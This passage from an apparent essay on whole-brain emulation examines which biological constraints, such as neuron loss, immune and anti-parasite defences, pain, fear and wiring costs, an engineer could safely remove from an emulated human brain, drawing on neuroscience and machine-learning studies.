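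Compensation would also hide the harm, so an engineer who deleted neurons in small batches might see normal behaviour after each batch until the emulation could no longer compensate. Tests would need to include strong signals, fine distinctions and new learning. Even a neuron that stays silent throughout testing may be useful later. In *Compensatory variability in network parameters enhances memory performance*, Abdelrahman, Vasilaki and Lin (2021) simulated a fly's 2,000 Kenyon cells with realistic differences in their inputs and thresholds. More than half of the cells never responded to any of 20 odours, but fewer were silent when the researchers used 100.

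The measured damage from pruning, which removes connections from a trained artificial network, depends on the test. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed half of the connections from very large language models without retraining them, and the models still predicted text almost as well. The same year, Ajay Jaiswal and colleagues tested pruned language models on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. Performance sometimes dropped substantially after the models lost only 25 to 30 per cent of their connections. An emulated person might similarly hold a normal conversation after pruning and yet have forgotten a good deal.

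Connections that a network no longer needs may also have helped it learn. Researchers can often remove 90 per cent of the connections from a trained image-recognition network without reducing its accuracy, but a network that starts out that small usually learns less well. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found in 2019 that the small network could learn well if its connections started with the same random values as they had in the large network. A large network may therefore learn more reliably because it is more likely to contain a set of connections whose starting values let them learn well.

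Brains may be able to spare a smaller share of their connections than these networks can. Most artificial networks train without any penalty for extra connections, whereas a brain has to supply its synapses with energy and has already pruned many of them in childhood. Engineers also usually prune a network after training, while a person keeps learning.

Protecting an emulation's neurons would be safer than deleting them. An engineer could leave out the gradual cell death of ageing, which would preserve precision and room for new memories. An operator who needed to save computation could slow the emulation down instead of deleting neurons. If deletion were unavoidable, the operator could store the neurons and put them back later, but their synapses would not reflect anything the person had learned in the meantime.

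## Defences against infection and parasites

Infection can kill neurons, and some parasites change their host's behaviour to their own advantage. An emulation can't catch a biological virus, but several of the brain's defences against viruses also regulate signals between neurons or help to build circuits, so an engineer might not be able to leave them all out.

### The blood-brain barrier

The cells that line the brain's blood vessels fit together so tightly that most microbes, and many chemicals, can't pass from the blood into the brain. This blood-brain barrier would also shut out substances the brain needs, so its cells have to carry in hormones such as insulin. *Invisible Designers* (Del Giudice, 2019) explains that they also use energy to pump out toxins. The seal can't be complete either, because the hypothalamus has to release hormones into the blood and the nerves for smell have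 to come in from the nose. Parasites can exploit such gaps. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness may enter where the barrier is leaky, though researchers are still unsure of its route.

The barrier also removes dopamine, glutamate and GABA from the brain, which probably helps to regulate signalling between neurons. Researchers have altered animals' behaviour by changing how the barrier's pumps work, without getting any drug across it.

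An emulation could do without the seal, but its software would still have to remove these substances at about the same rate. It would also need a value for each hormone that the brain used to receive from the blood. Without leptin, for example, the emulation might save energy as the food-restricted mice did.

### Sickness behaviour

People with flu lie down, lose their appetite, avoid company and feel low, even if the virus never reaches the brain. Biologists call this *sickness behaviour*. Immune cells release signalling proteins called cytokines. Some cross the blood-brain barrier, and others act through the vagus nerve, which connects the internal organs to the brain. These signals change how the brain makes and breaks down serotonin and dopamine. The usual explanation is that resting leaves the body more energy to fight the infection.

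An emulation has no infections, so sickness behaviour would only make it miserable. Engineers could prevent it without removing any circuits by holding the simulated cytokines at the level of a healthy person. A healthy level is safer than zero because the brain also uses some immune molecules for other purposes. Holding cytokines at that level would also help someone who was ill when scanned. Some types of depression are associated with raised inflammation, and Del Giudice describes trials of anti-inflammatory drugs for depression as promising but mixed.

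### Immune proteins that remove synapses

Microglia are immune cells that live in the brain and engulf microbes, dead cells and debris. *Complement*, a group of proteins that mark things for removal, helps immune cells find many of their targets. One of these proteins, C1q, attaches to an unwanted cell and starts a chain of reactions that coats the cell with another, C3. Cells with a matching receptor, CR3, then engulf the coated cell.

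Ben Barres's team at Stanford found that complement also marks synapses for removal. In newborn mice, axons from both eyes connect to the same part of the thalamus, and over about ten days the surplus connections disappear until each eye has its own area. In *The classical complement cascade mediates CNS synapse elimination* (2007), the team reported that mice without C1q or C3 kept many of the surplus connections. In Stanford Medicine's *Immune system cascade may prune brain synapses for better or worse* (2008), Barres said the team had identified the "long-mysterious mechanism" of synapse removal.

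In *Microglia Sculpt Postnatal Neural Circuits in an Activity and Complement-Dependent Manner*, Schafer, Lehrman and colleagues (2012) used a different dye to label the axons from each eye in mice. Five days after birth, microglia in the thalamus contained pieces of axon from both eyes, and four days later they contained far fewer. When the researchers silenced one eye with a drug, microglia engulfed more of that eye's connections than of the other's. When the researchers made one eye more active, microglia engulfed more from the untreated eye. Disrupting CR3 or C3 caused lasting faults in the mice's wiring.

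Anyone who grew an emulation from an infant's brain would need to know how microglia select which connections to remove. They might remove connections that are less active than their neighbours, or those whose activity falls below a fixed level. Schafer and colleagues' results fit both rules. But if an engineer doubled every firing rate, the first rule would still remove the same connections, while the second would remove too few.

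More recent experiments cast doubt on whether microglia are necessary at all. O’Keeffe, Booker and colleagues (2025), in *Typical development of synaptic and neuronal properties can proceed without microglia*, studied mice that lack microglia for life because of a genetic deletion. The connections from the two eyes separated normally, even though the mice's brains made over 95 per cent less of the RNA that codes for C1q. The table compares these mice with two other strains. It draws on O’Keeffe and colleagues, two reviews (*C1q as a target molecule to treat human disease* and *Bidirectional Microglia-Neuron Communication in the Healthy Brain*), and Gongwer, Etienne and colleagues (2026), in *Microglia regulate nucleus accumbens synaptic development and circuit function*.

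| What the mice lacked | Connections from the two eyes | Elsewhere in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| C1q | Stayed mixed | Surplus excitatory connections and signs of epilepsy, but normal pruning in the hearing pathway |
| A receptor found mainly on microglia (CX3CR1) | Separated normally | Extra sites for excitatory synapses in the hippocampus for a time |
| Microglia | Separated normally | Normal synapse numbers in the hippocampus, but too few excitatory synapses in the nucleus accumbens at three weeks |

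O'Keeffe and colleagues suggest several ways to reconcile the results. Abnormal microglia may do more harm than no microglia. Mice bred without a complement protein lack it throughout the body, and complement also affects blood vessels and the movement of young neurons. Astrocytes might take over the work of missing microglia, although the researchers found no sign that astrocytes were engulfing more synaptic material than usual.

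Other mechanisms could also make up for the loss. According to *Complement Dependent Synaptic Reorganisation During Critical Periods of Brain Development*, mice without C1q or C3 still remove some synapses, and a different family of immune molecules, MHC class I, can also drive this removal. *The role of microglia in early neurodevelopment* describes mice that lost their microglia soon after birth and had surplus connections only temporarily. An emulated infant might do without simulated microglia in the thalamus, but only if the software included whatever removes the surplus connections in their absence.

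Microglia also help synapses to form. Gongwer and colleagues studied the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation and avoiding threats. Mice without microglia had too few excitatory synapses there at three weeks of age, but mostly normal synaptic measurements as adults. Their behaviour was still unusual. They learned faster than other mice to escape a shock by climbing onto a platform when a tone sounded, but were slower to go there the next day. They also spent less time in exposed places, a common sign of anxiety in mice.

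When the researchers depleted microglia only in the nucleus accumbens, and only around the second week of life, the mice again grew up more anxious. They remembered the platform normally, so the first group's memory problem may have come from lacking microglia in adulthood, in another brain region, or at another age. Most of the behavioural tests compared groups of only five to nine mice. Even so, an engineer who left microglia out of an emulated childhood could not rely on an adult synapse count to show that the omission did no harm.

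### Protection early in life, disease later

An adult brain has already removed most of its surplus synapses, so an emulation copied from it has less need of complement, and reproducing complement could do harm. The complement protein C1q normally declines in adult neurons, but Barres's team found that it rose again early in a mouse version of glaucoma. *Timing of global C1q deletion differentially regulates cognition and pathology* describes mice bred to develop features of Alzheimer's disease. Deleting C1q when the mice were 11 weeks old partly prevented the loss of synapses, leaving one part of the hippocampus with 88 per cent of the normal density at ten months. Deleting it at 20 weeks had no statistically clear effect on synapse density.

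A healthy adult emulation could therefore probably run with complement switched off. Because the mice without microglia had trouble remembering the platform, any trial of the change should test new memories.

The gene variant APOE ε4 is also helpful early in life and harmful later. Bostrom and colleagues note that it reduces diarrhoea in childhood, and may protect the developing brain, but raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease from middle age. Natural selection can favour such a variant because a child who dies leaves no descendants, whereas most people who develop dementia have already had children. Bostrom and colleagues suggest giving people the variant for childhood and silencing it later.

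An adult emulation has already had any childhood benefit, and it can't get diarrhoea. Engineers could therefore leave out the disease process without losing any benefit, as long as they kept the normal functions of the APOE protein. In an emulation grown from an infant's brain, the variant might help development, which is a reason to reproduce its early effects until someone finds out what they are.

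### Did parasites make the brain more complicated?

Rats infected with the single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* lose their aversion to the smell of cats, and may become attracted to it. This helps the parasite, which has to get into a cat to complete its life cycle. Manipulation of this kind has evolved independently at least 20 times. Del Giudice argues that animals must have evolved defences against it, and that these may be why the brain's chemical signalling looks more complicated than its tasks require. He presents the defences as candidates for investigation, and doesn't claim to have shown that any of them works.

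One possible defence is for receptors to respond weakly to a signalling chemical, or for the brain to clear it quickly, so that a parasite has to produce more of it. Another is to send signals in pulses. GnRH, a hormone from the hypothalamus, stimulates the reproductive system when released in pulses but suppresses it at steady levels, so a parasite would have to get the timing right. Random differences between individuals might also help, since a parasite adapted to one host's signals would be less well adapted to the next host's. Duplicate pathways and feedback could limit the damage from a successful attack, as they might after an injury.

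The brain could also defend itself by using mixtures of chemicals as signals. More than 30 chemicals adjust the neural circuit that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. If a parasite had to release the right three of 30 together, there would be 4,060 possible combinations, compared with 30 single chemicals. This protects the host only if a partly correct mixture does nothing for the parasite. If each correct chemical helps a little, the parasite can evolve the mixture one ingredient at a time.

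Del Giudice's hypothesis leads to several predictions:

- Small animals, which can't afford elaborate defences, should be easier to manipulate.
- Related species that face different manipulative parasites should differ in receptor numbers or in how fast they clear signalling chemicals.
- A population freed from a parasite should lose some of the random variation in its signals, much as birds' eggs became less variable where no other species laid eggs in their nests.
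- Disabling a suspected defence should make an animal easier to manipulate.
- Psychiatric drugs should work better in pulses or combinations than as a steady dose of one substance.

Most of the evidence so far concerns the first. Researchers have found complex manipulation in ants, snails and small crustaceans, but not in large warm-blooded animals. An injection of serotonin makes one small crustacean behave as if it had a parasitic worm, whereas extra dopamine does not make rats seek out cats and may make them more cautious. The rats' response might reflect a defence, but *Toxoplasma* also raises testosterone, so dopamine alone may not reproduce the effects of infection.

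Most parasites that alter brain chemistry make the host produce the chemicals. The jewel wasp is an exception. It injects dopamine, or something like it, into the brain of a cockroach not much bigger than itself. Del Giudice sees this as a sign that smaller parasites are kept from attacking directly by the amount of signalling chemical they would have to make. But a microbe would struggle to make enough dopamine for a rat's brain even if rats had never evolved any defence.

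Two modelling studies he cites show that the process is possible in principle, but not that it happened in brains. In one, parasites took much longer to imitate more complicated signals. In the other, signalling networks under attack evolved more redundancy.

The main objection, which Del Giudice acknowledges, is that the same features have other explanations. Mixtures allow finer control, pulses resist noise and may save energy, and random differences between individuals could come from imperfect development. The hypothesis is also hard to refute by studying one species, because a defence that parasites can't break counts as a success, and one they no longer attack may be a "frozen" relic of an old conflict. Comparing species and disabling particular defences in experiments would be much more informative.

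No parasite has been shown to manipulate people for its own benefit, except by causing simple symptoms such as coughing. Our brains may be too well defended, or parasites may gain little from manipulating us because predators so rarely eat us. However, the rabies virus causes a coordinated set of symptoms in people, including agitation and a fear of water, so a large brain does not protect against every attack. Those symptoms probably evolved to spread the virus between other animals, since people almost never pass rabies to one another.

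### When the intruder is a person

Even if some complicated signals began as defences, an engineer could not safely simplify them. Cells that receive pulses of GnRH depend on their timing, so replacing the pulses with a steady signal at their average level would shut down the system they drive. Feedback that counteracts interference by parasites would also counteract an engineer's changes. Del Giudice suggests that such feedback may be one reason antidepressants suddenly stop working in 10 to 20 per cent of patients.

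These defences would do little against someone who tampered with stored synapses, because they only resist attacks that act through chemicals. An intruder with a stolen copy could also practise on it, trying thousands of changes and restoring the original after each one. Many parasites get only one chance per host, for example when they need a predator to eat it, and natural selection takes generations to improve their methods. Differences between people's brains would not hinder the intruder, because the copy would match the target's brain. An attack that worked on the copy would probably work on every other recent copy of the same person.

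The biological defences would still offer some protection against an intruder who could change the simulated hormones or drugs but not the synapses. Feedback might counteract a sudden rise in dopamine, as it does in a living brain.

While an emulation is paused, software can detect changes to its synapses by calculating a fingerprint, a short number derived from all their values, and comparing it with one stored earlier. Once the emulation is running, learning also changes its synapses, so the software would need a way to distinguish learning from interference.

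## Motives that depend on having a vulnerable body

Some motives protect a body that can starve, be injured or catch a disease, and an emulation might not have such a body. Hunger makes an animal look for food, pain makes it rest an injured leg, and fear keeps it away from predators. Disgust makes it avoid rotten food and sick companions, so its immune cells have fewer microbes to fight. People also know that they will die, and most of them dread it, which gives them another reason to protect their bodies.

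People care about their motives in a way they don't care about long conduction delays, so an engineer who treated both as settings left over from a constraint that no longer applies might remove something people want to keep. What a person values can differ from what left the most descendants, which Bostrom and colleagues call value discordance. For example, someone might happily give up toothache but refuse to stop being frightened for a child, even when the fear does the child no good. Biologists can establish what a motive does, but not whether the person would be better off without it.

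Editing a motive can also change the person's opinion of the edit. Someone who no longer fears death will probably say they don't miss the fear, and they might say so even if they had lost something important. Their judgment before the edit is better evidence, although the fear may bias it.

### People who have never felt pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. All six had injured their lips or tongue by biting them in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also had broken bones or bone infections, which doctors recognised only later because the child had limped or stopped using a limb. The researchers had first heard of the condition through a boy who performed in the street, putting knives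 through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

The children had inherited two broken copies of a gene for a sodium channel that pain-sensing nerve cells need. They could still feel touch, pressure, tickling, warmth and cold, and their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal. The independence premise therefore looks fairly sound for pain itself, but it fails for the channel, which has other uses. In 2011 Jan Weiss and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people who lack the channel can't smell. Mice that lack it throughout the body die soon after birth, apparently because they don't feed. Mice that lack it only in pain-sensing cells are less sensitive to pain, so an engineer would do better to disable it only there.

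Without pain to stop them, the children did things that harmed them. An emulation in a simulated world without injuries would avoid this harm, but one that controlled a robot would need some other warning of damage. Knowledge can help. The older children had worked out what ought to hurt, and pretended to be in pain after football tackles. But a child has to survive long enough to learn this, and knowing that something is harmful often deters less than pain does.

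Worry can also partly replace pain in protecting the body. *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) describes "Kim", a woman born unable to feel touch, temperature or pain on her skin. At school she once picked up a pan straight from the oven and noticed the burn only hours later, when she saw blisters. Kim has a law degree, close friends and normal social skills, but also mild clinical anxiety. Among other things, she fears that her appendix will burst without her feeling it. The researchers regard her anxiety partly as useful vigilance, so removing one unpleasant motive while the body remains fragile may simply increase another.

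### Judging other people's pain

People who have never felt pain can still recognise it in others. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared people born insensitive to pain with a control group. The two groups gave similar ratings to verbal descriptions of painful situations and were about equally ready to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, the pain-insensitive group rated the injuries as less painful and found them less upsetting than the control group did. Within the pain-insensitive group, people with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings, which was not true of the controls.

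A later brain-imaging study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues suggests how people who can't feel pain empathize with those who can. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that 13 pain-insensitive people and 13 controls were scanned while they watched injuries and pained faces. In both groups, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, two areas that respond to a person's own pain, became active. More activity there went with more physical arousal only in the controls. In the pain-insensitive group, people with higher empathy scores showed more activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective. They may also have drawn on their own experiences of feelings such as grief.

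An emulation that had never felt pain might comfort someone who was crying, but underestimate how badly someone was injured if they kept quiet about it.

### A woman with almost no fear

The patient S.M. has a rare genetic disease that destroyed her amygdalae, two structures deep in the brain. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, tried to frighten her. S.M. had always said she hated snakes, but in a pet shop she held one for more than three minutes and asked 15 times to touch the larger, more dangerous ones. Her fear never rose above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house, she walked ahead of a group of strangers and startled one of the actors by poking him in the head. Frightening films entertained her, although she said most people would find them scary.

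S.M. still felt happiness, anger, sadness and disgust, so fear seems largely separable from the other basic emotions. But her lack of fear has been dangerous. People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she was nearly killed in an act of domestic violence. She keeps returning to situations she should avoid.

Two years later, researchers asked S.M. and two other people with similar brain damage to breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), they gasped, tried to tear off their masks and said afterwards that the feeling was completely new. One of the researchers, John Wemmie, had expected no panic, because the amygdala detects carbon dioxide in mice. But Feinstein and colleagues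 had predicted in 2011 that fear triggered from inside the body would survive such damage, because it probably begins in the brainstem.

Removing fear from an emulation would therefore take more than one change. Disabling its amygdala would leave it able to panic about suffocation. If the software then set the simulated level of carbon dioxide in its blood too high, the emulation could feel that it was suffocating, even though it did not need air, until someone corrected the level.

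### Growing up without a motive, or losing it later

The pain-insensitive people had their whole childhood to find other ways of understanding pain. Kim learned from her parents' faces, voices and movements that they loved her, although she couldn't feel them hold her. An adult emulation would remember pain, which might help it judge other people's injuries, but it would have had no practice at managing without pain. For example, a cook who has always let go of hot handles because they hurt has never had to learn to check them first.

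S.M. is an intermediate case because she lost her amygdalae in late childhood, according to Medical News Today. She had presumably felt fear before then, and she still knows what frightens other people, but that knowledge has not kept her safe.

Experiments that temporarily reduce pain in adults are closer to an edit of a digital brain, but their results conflict. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, hypnosis that dulled people's own pain also weakened their brain responses to other people's pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* gave 45 people a placebo gel that dulled pain in the right hand, and they responded as strongly as before to pictures of injured right hands. However, they could still feel pain elsewhere in their bodies. Neither experiment tested the effect of years without pain. More pain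 doesn't reliably mean more empathy, since *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* cites evidence that chronic pain can reduce activity in brain networks involved in empathy.

The difficulty of removing pain also depends on where an engineer intervenes. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who still found pain distressing after losing much of the insula, the cingulate cortex and the amygdala, the areas researchers had most often linked to pain's unpleasantness. Removing pain from an adult brain could therefore require changes in many places. Blocking the incoming signal would be simpler, as the children with the broken sodium channel show, and an engineer could undo it by turning the signal back on.

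### Do feelings depend on a body that can fail?

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio would object to removing the body's signals altogether. He defines feelings as "the expression of human flourishing or human distress" in mind and body, as *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) recounts. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, apply this view to machines. They point out that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Their argument, extended to an emulation, runs roughly as follows:

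1. A living thing survives only by keeping its internal states, such as temperature and blood sugar, within certain limits. This regulation is called homeostasis.
2. Feelings are the mental expression of how well that regulation is going.
3. Feelings are what make some outcomes matter to the creature itself.
4. An emulation without a body would have nothing to regulate.
5. It would therefore have no feelings of its own, and nothing would matter to it.

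The claim that feelings depend on homeostasis fits hunger, pain and the panic of suffocation well, but fits pride in a proof or enjoyment of a joke less well. Kim's case counts a little against a strong version of the claim. She describes anxiety as a racing mind and an urge to swallow, and anger as "a war in [her] head", without the pounding heart or damp palms that other people mention. But her brain still regulates a living body, and she has occasional internal sensations, so she is not an example of feeling without homeostasis.

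The claim that feelings make things matter may be true only of how values begin. A baby may first love its mother because she feeds it, but an adult can love her long after she has stopped. If values can outlast the needs that produced them, an emulation of an adult's brain might keep that person's values without a body.

The usual reply is that a brain learns about its body only through nerve signals, chemicals and physical conditions such as temperature, and that a simulated body could supply all of these. A faithful emulation would respond to simulated low blood sugar just as the original brain responded to real low blood sugar. Man and Damasio leave room for this reply by suggesting that a process resembling homeostasis might give a machine something like feelings.

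A defender of the bodily view can answer that such signals would be a pretence, because nothing bad would happen if the simulated blood sugar fell. But an engineer could give the signals consequences. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which Damasio co-wrote, lists ways to do this in simulated agents, such as blurring an agent's vision when its energy runs low or letting damage to its limbs accumulate. Low blood sugar would then impair the emulation, restoring some of the vulnerability that the move to a computer had removed. The emulation's behaviour still couldn't settle whether it actually felt anything.

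Engineers editing a human emulation would be safer holding the body's signals at comfortable levels than removing them. They could do this with the cytokines that cause sickness behaviour, for example. The brain has received such signals since before birth, so their absence would be less familiar to it than constant good health.

### Courage, care and a life without end

Some philosophers argue that vulnerability gives human life much of its value. Martha Nussbaum made this case in the 1980s by considering the gods of Greek myth, who cannot die. She argued that courage largely consists in how a person faces death and serious harm, so the gods can't have it in the form we admire. Their love is also lighter than ours, because they can't risk their lives for each other.

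An emulation with backups would have fewer occasions for courage, but it could still risk disgrace, imprisonment, suffering or the loss of a friend. The fact that a virtue depends on a danger is also a poor reason to preserve the danger. For example, we vaccinate people even though epidemics give nurses a chance to be brave.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) emphasises care instead. Everyone begins life helpless, most people become ill or disabled at some point, and we learn generosity by giving and receiving help. Someone who forgot this dependence would misunderstand what they owe to others. But an emulation would also have good reason to remember its dependence, because it would rely on whoever owned its computer, supplied its electricity and maintained its software, arguably more completely than a healthy adult relies on anyone.

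Bernard Williams's 1973 essay on endless life, "The Makropulos Case," discusses a play in which a woman has taken an elixir and lived for more than 300 years, always at the age of 42. Everything bores her, and she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thought that our reasons to go on living come from desires that don't depend on assuming we will be alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. He thought these desires would eventually run out if a person's character stayed the same, but if it kept changing, the person alive in the distant future might have aims that mean nothing to the person today.

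John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that people can keep enjoying many pleasures, such as music, food and friendship, if they space them suitably. An emulation could also choose to stop running, so having backups would not force it to live forever. But removing its capacity for boredom would not answer Williams, because someone who can't be bored may still have nothing left that they want to do.

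Christov-Moore and colleagues hypothesize that a learning agent that can be damaged or destroyed should, over a long enough period, learn to look after other agents. They reason that such an agent has to keep its future options open, and other agents can expand or limit those options.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a simple version of this idea. Two simulated agents each needed energy, but only one had food, which it could eat or pass to its partner. If either went hungry for ten steps in a row, the run ended for both. The agent with food rarely shared when its reward depended only on its own energy, and seeing its partner's energy level made no difference. It shared when the researchers added half of the partner's need to its own:

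*D* = *D*<sub>self</sub> + 0.5*D*<sub>partner</sub>.

Vulnerability alone therefore did not produce care, at least in this small world, where the agent was not rewarded for keeping the run going. The formula also implies that an agent could care without being vulnerable. If an engineer set *D*<sub>self</sub> to zero, the agent would still have a reason to feed its partner.

In another version, the agent could see only its partner's outward expression, which it learned to read by matching its own expressions to its own energy levels. An agent that had never been hungry would have had no examples to learn from, but one that lost its hunger after training could keep what it had learned. If people learn in a similar way, removing a motive from an adult emulation would harm its understanding of others less than emulating a childhood without that motive.

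### An emulation with hourly backups

Suppose an operator saves an emulation every hour, and the emulated person expects to live another 40 years. If the computer fails at a random moment, the restored emulation loses half an hour of memory on average, but the person still fears the failure as if it would take all 40 years.

We can calculate how cautious a digital brain should be. A ten-minute precaution is worthwhile if the chance of destruction multiplied by the time that would be lost is more than ten minutes.

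| Situation | Average loss if the running copy is destroyed | Risk that justifies a ten-minute precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 40 years | 1 in 2.1 million |
| Backup that always works | 30 minutes | 1 in 3 |
| Backup that fails once in 1,000 times | 15 days | 1 in 2,100 |

Even if a backup rarely fails, nearly all of the expected loss comes from those failures. The right amount of fear is then about a thousandth of the original. A threat to every copy at once, such as an operator who plans to delete them all, still puts the full 40 years at risk.

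The table assumes that the restored emulation is the same person. Someone who thinks survival requires one continuous process would say that the running person dies in the crash and a near-duplicate from an hour earlier takes over. On that view, the original level of fear was correct. Measurement can't resolve this disagreement, so the person should decide between these views before the edit.

Losing even an hour of memory could cause problems. If the emulation apologised to a friend at ten past three and crashed at half past, the friend would remember the apology but the emulation would not. The emulation would also have forgotten what led to the crash, so it might keep returning to the same danger, as S.M. did because she lacked fear. It would need a record of what had happened, stored outside its brain.

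| Choice | When one machine may fail | When every copy is in danger | With people who have no backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the fear alone | Needless terror | Appropriate fear | Shares their caution |
| Retune it to the likely loss | Mild concern | Appropriate fear | Probably still understands their caution |
| Delete it | No concern | Must rely on reasoning | May misjudge what they are risking |

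Retuning looks best but is the hardest to carry out. Fear of heights or of a raised knife begins before a person can think about whether they have a backup. The emulation also would not learn to relax through experience in the usual way, because it would never remember having survived a crash. It might have to practise in simulated dangers, as people with phobias do in therapy, while keeping its fear for others.

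Deleting fear would leave an emulation some reasons to survive, such as wanting to finish a novel. The greater risk may be to its relationships, because guilt and shame often include a fear of what others will think and might weaken if fear were deleted. During the three months that S.M. kept an electronic diary, the only feelings she consistently rated at the lowest level were guilt, shame and those related to fear. However, the researchers had no comparable diaries from healthy people, who might also report little guilt at random moments.

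Protectiveness, patience with cautious people and gratitude to someone who takes a risk could weaken too, because they depend on understanding what danger means to someone else. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* finds that people with psychopathy and people with amygdala damage have similar deficits in fear, including trouble recognising it in others' faces. But S.M., who has amygdala damage, has never been convicted of a crime and has been the victim of many, so a lack of fear is apparently not enough to make someone callous.

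### What copied workers might become

Sotala expects some uploads to accept deletion as long as other copies of them survive. Such copies might make large sacrifices for one another and use psychological techniques to strengthen the bond. Their concern for their own group could grow as their concern for themselves shrank, but this would not make them kinder to outsiders. Sotala also warns that an upload might relieve its distress about friends dying by making itself believe that they never die, and would then no longer want to correct the belief.

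The economist Robin Hanson predicts that employers would copy whichever digital mind was willing to work for the lowest wage, until pay fell to the cost of running the hardware. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines copies that exist for a few hours to do one task, and suggests that they might see their ending as similar to forgetting a party.

If Hanson is right, the market would favour emulations that don't mind being deleted. A copy that insists on another year of life after an eight-hour task needs about 1,100 times as much computing, at the same speed, as one that accepts deletion when the task ends, and few employers would pay for it. The most common emulations could then be those that fear death least, whether or not losing that fear had been good for them. A shortage would again have shaped their motives, this time a shortage of computing power.

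## Constraints that improve what a network learns

Shortages affect what a brain learns as well as what it wants, and the effect isn't always bad. A learning system with few resources may have to find a simple solution where a system with more would use a complicated one, and simple solutions often work better on new problems. Removing a shortage could therefore make the brain learn less well, even if the rest of the brain readjusted.

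### Two networks that fit the same data

Suppose an artificial network reports a room's temperature using two thermometers. It multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results. During training both thermometers always show the correct temperature, so any two weights that add to 1 fit the data perfectly. One network ends up with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and another with 3 and −2.

Later, when the room is at 20 degrees, the thermometers show 21 and 19. The first network reports 20 degrees, and the second reports 3 × 21 − 2 × 19 = 25. Both networks fit the training data equally well, but a penalty on the sum of the squared weights would have favoured the first, because that sum is 0.5 for the first network and 13 for the second.

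An *inductive bias* is anything that makes a learning system favour some solutions over others that fit its experience equally well. It helps only if it suits the problem. If the second thermometer had been in another room that happened to be at the same temperature during training, the best weights would have been 1 and 0, but the penalty would still have favoured 0.5 and 0.5.

The same thing happens in networks of realistic size. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (*Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, 2019) trained image-recognition networks with a penalty on large weights. Networks that had the penalty from the start misclassified about 5 per cent of new images. Those that got it only after 50 rounds of training misclassified about 7 per cent, although both groups fitted their training images almost perfectly.

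This is a serious objection to removing constraints. In the earlier example with *x* and *y*, the energy cost only subtracted from the benefit, so removing it and readjusting both traits raised the benefit from 20 to 36. But when a system learns, a cost can also be the reason it finds a good solution. The gain premise could then be false even for a brain that grew up without the constraint and had no old values to depend on. In *AI needs the constraints of the human brain*, Akarca similarly thinks that evolution often finds elegant solutions because it has to balance the energy a brain uses against the benefits.

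### Penalties on distance

In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues tested how penalizing wiring affects a network that is learning a task. According to the University of Cambridge, they gave each unit a position in a virtual space and made distant units harder to connect. The task was a much simplified maze. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the set-up. The network sees a goal on a grid, has to remember it through a delay, and then picks whichever of two options is closer to it. It has 100 units in a 5 × 5 × 4 block. The penalty for each connection is its strength multiplied by its length and by a measure of how easily signals can already pass between the two units by any route.

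The networks developed hubs (units with unusually many connections) and modules (groups of units connected mainly to one another). Single units also came to respond to mixtures of features, such as several locations in the maze. Brains have all of these properties. Sheeran and colleagues found that the penalty also strengthened modules in networks of spiking neurons that had learned to recognise spoken digits.

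It is less clear whether the penalty made the networks better at the task. Sheeran and colleagues present maze networks that reached over 90 per cent accuracy whether they were trained with the distance penalty or a simpler penalty on connection strength, so there is no sign that the distance penalty improved accuracy. Achterberg told the university that the brain-like structure is there because it helps with "brain-like challenges", but one of those challenges was the penalty itself, and hubs and modules might only save wiring.

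The difference between resembling a brain and performing well is much clearer in a harder task. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks whose 100 units stood for regions of the human left hemisphere. Each network saw a target, then three test patterns in turn, and had to respond only to the one that matched. Some networks had no spatial limits. In others, signals could enter only through visual regions and leave only through association regions. A third group had the same limits plus a penalty based on the real distances between regions. The researchers then checked whether each network's activity could predict brain scans of 100 people doing a different memory task.

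| Network | Accuracy | Rounds of training before performance levelled off | Predicted human brain activity better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial limits | 92% | 4,000 | No |
| Limited inputs and outputs | 74% | 21,200 | No |
| Limited inputs and outputs, and a distance penalty | 76% | 11,700 | Yes |

The most brain-like networks were much less accurate than the unconstrained ones and took nearly three times as long to train, so resembling a brain is not an advantage in itself.

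The table also shows a risk in removing constraints one at a time. Among networks with limited inputs and outputs, the distance penalty almost halved the training time. An engineer who removed only that penalty would move from the bottom row to the middle one and get a network that learned more slowly and was no more accurate. The network improves only if the other limits are removed too.

### When a wiring limit suits the task

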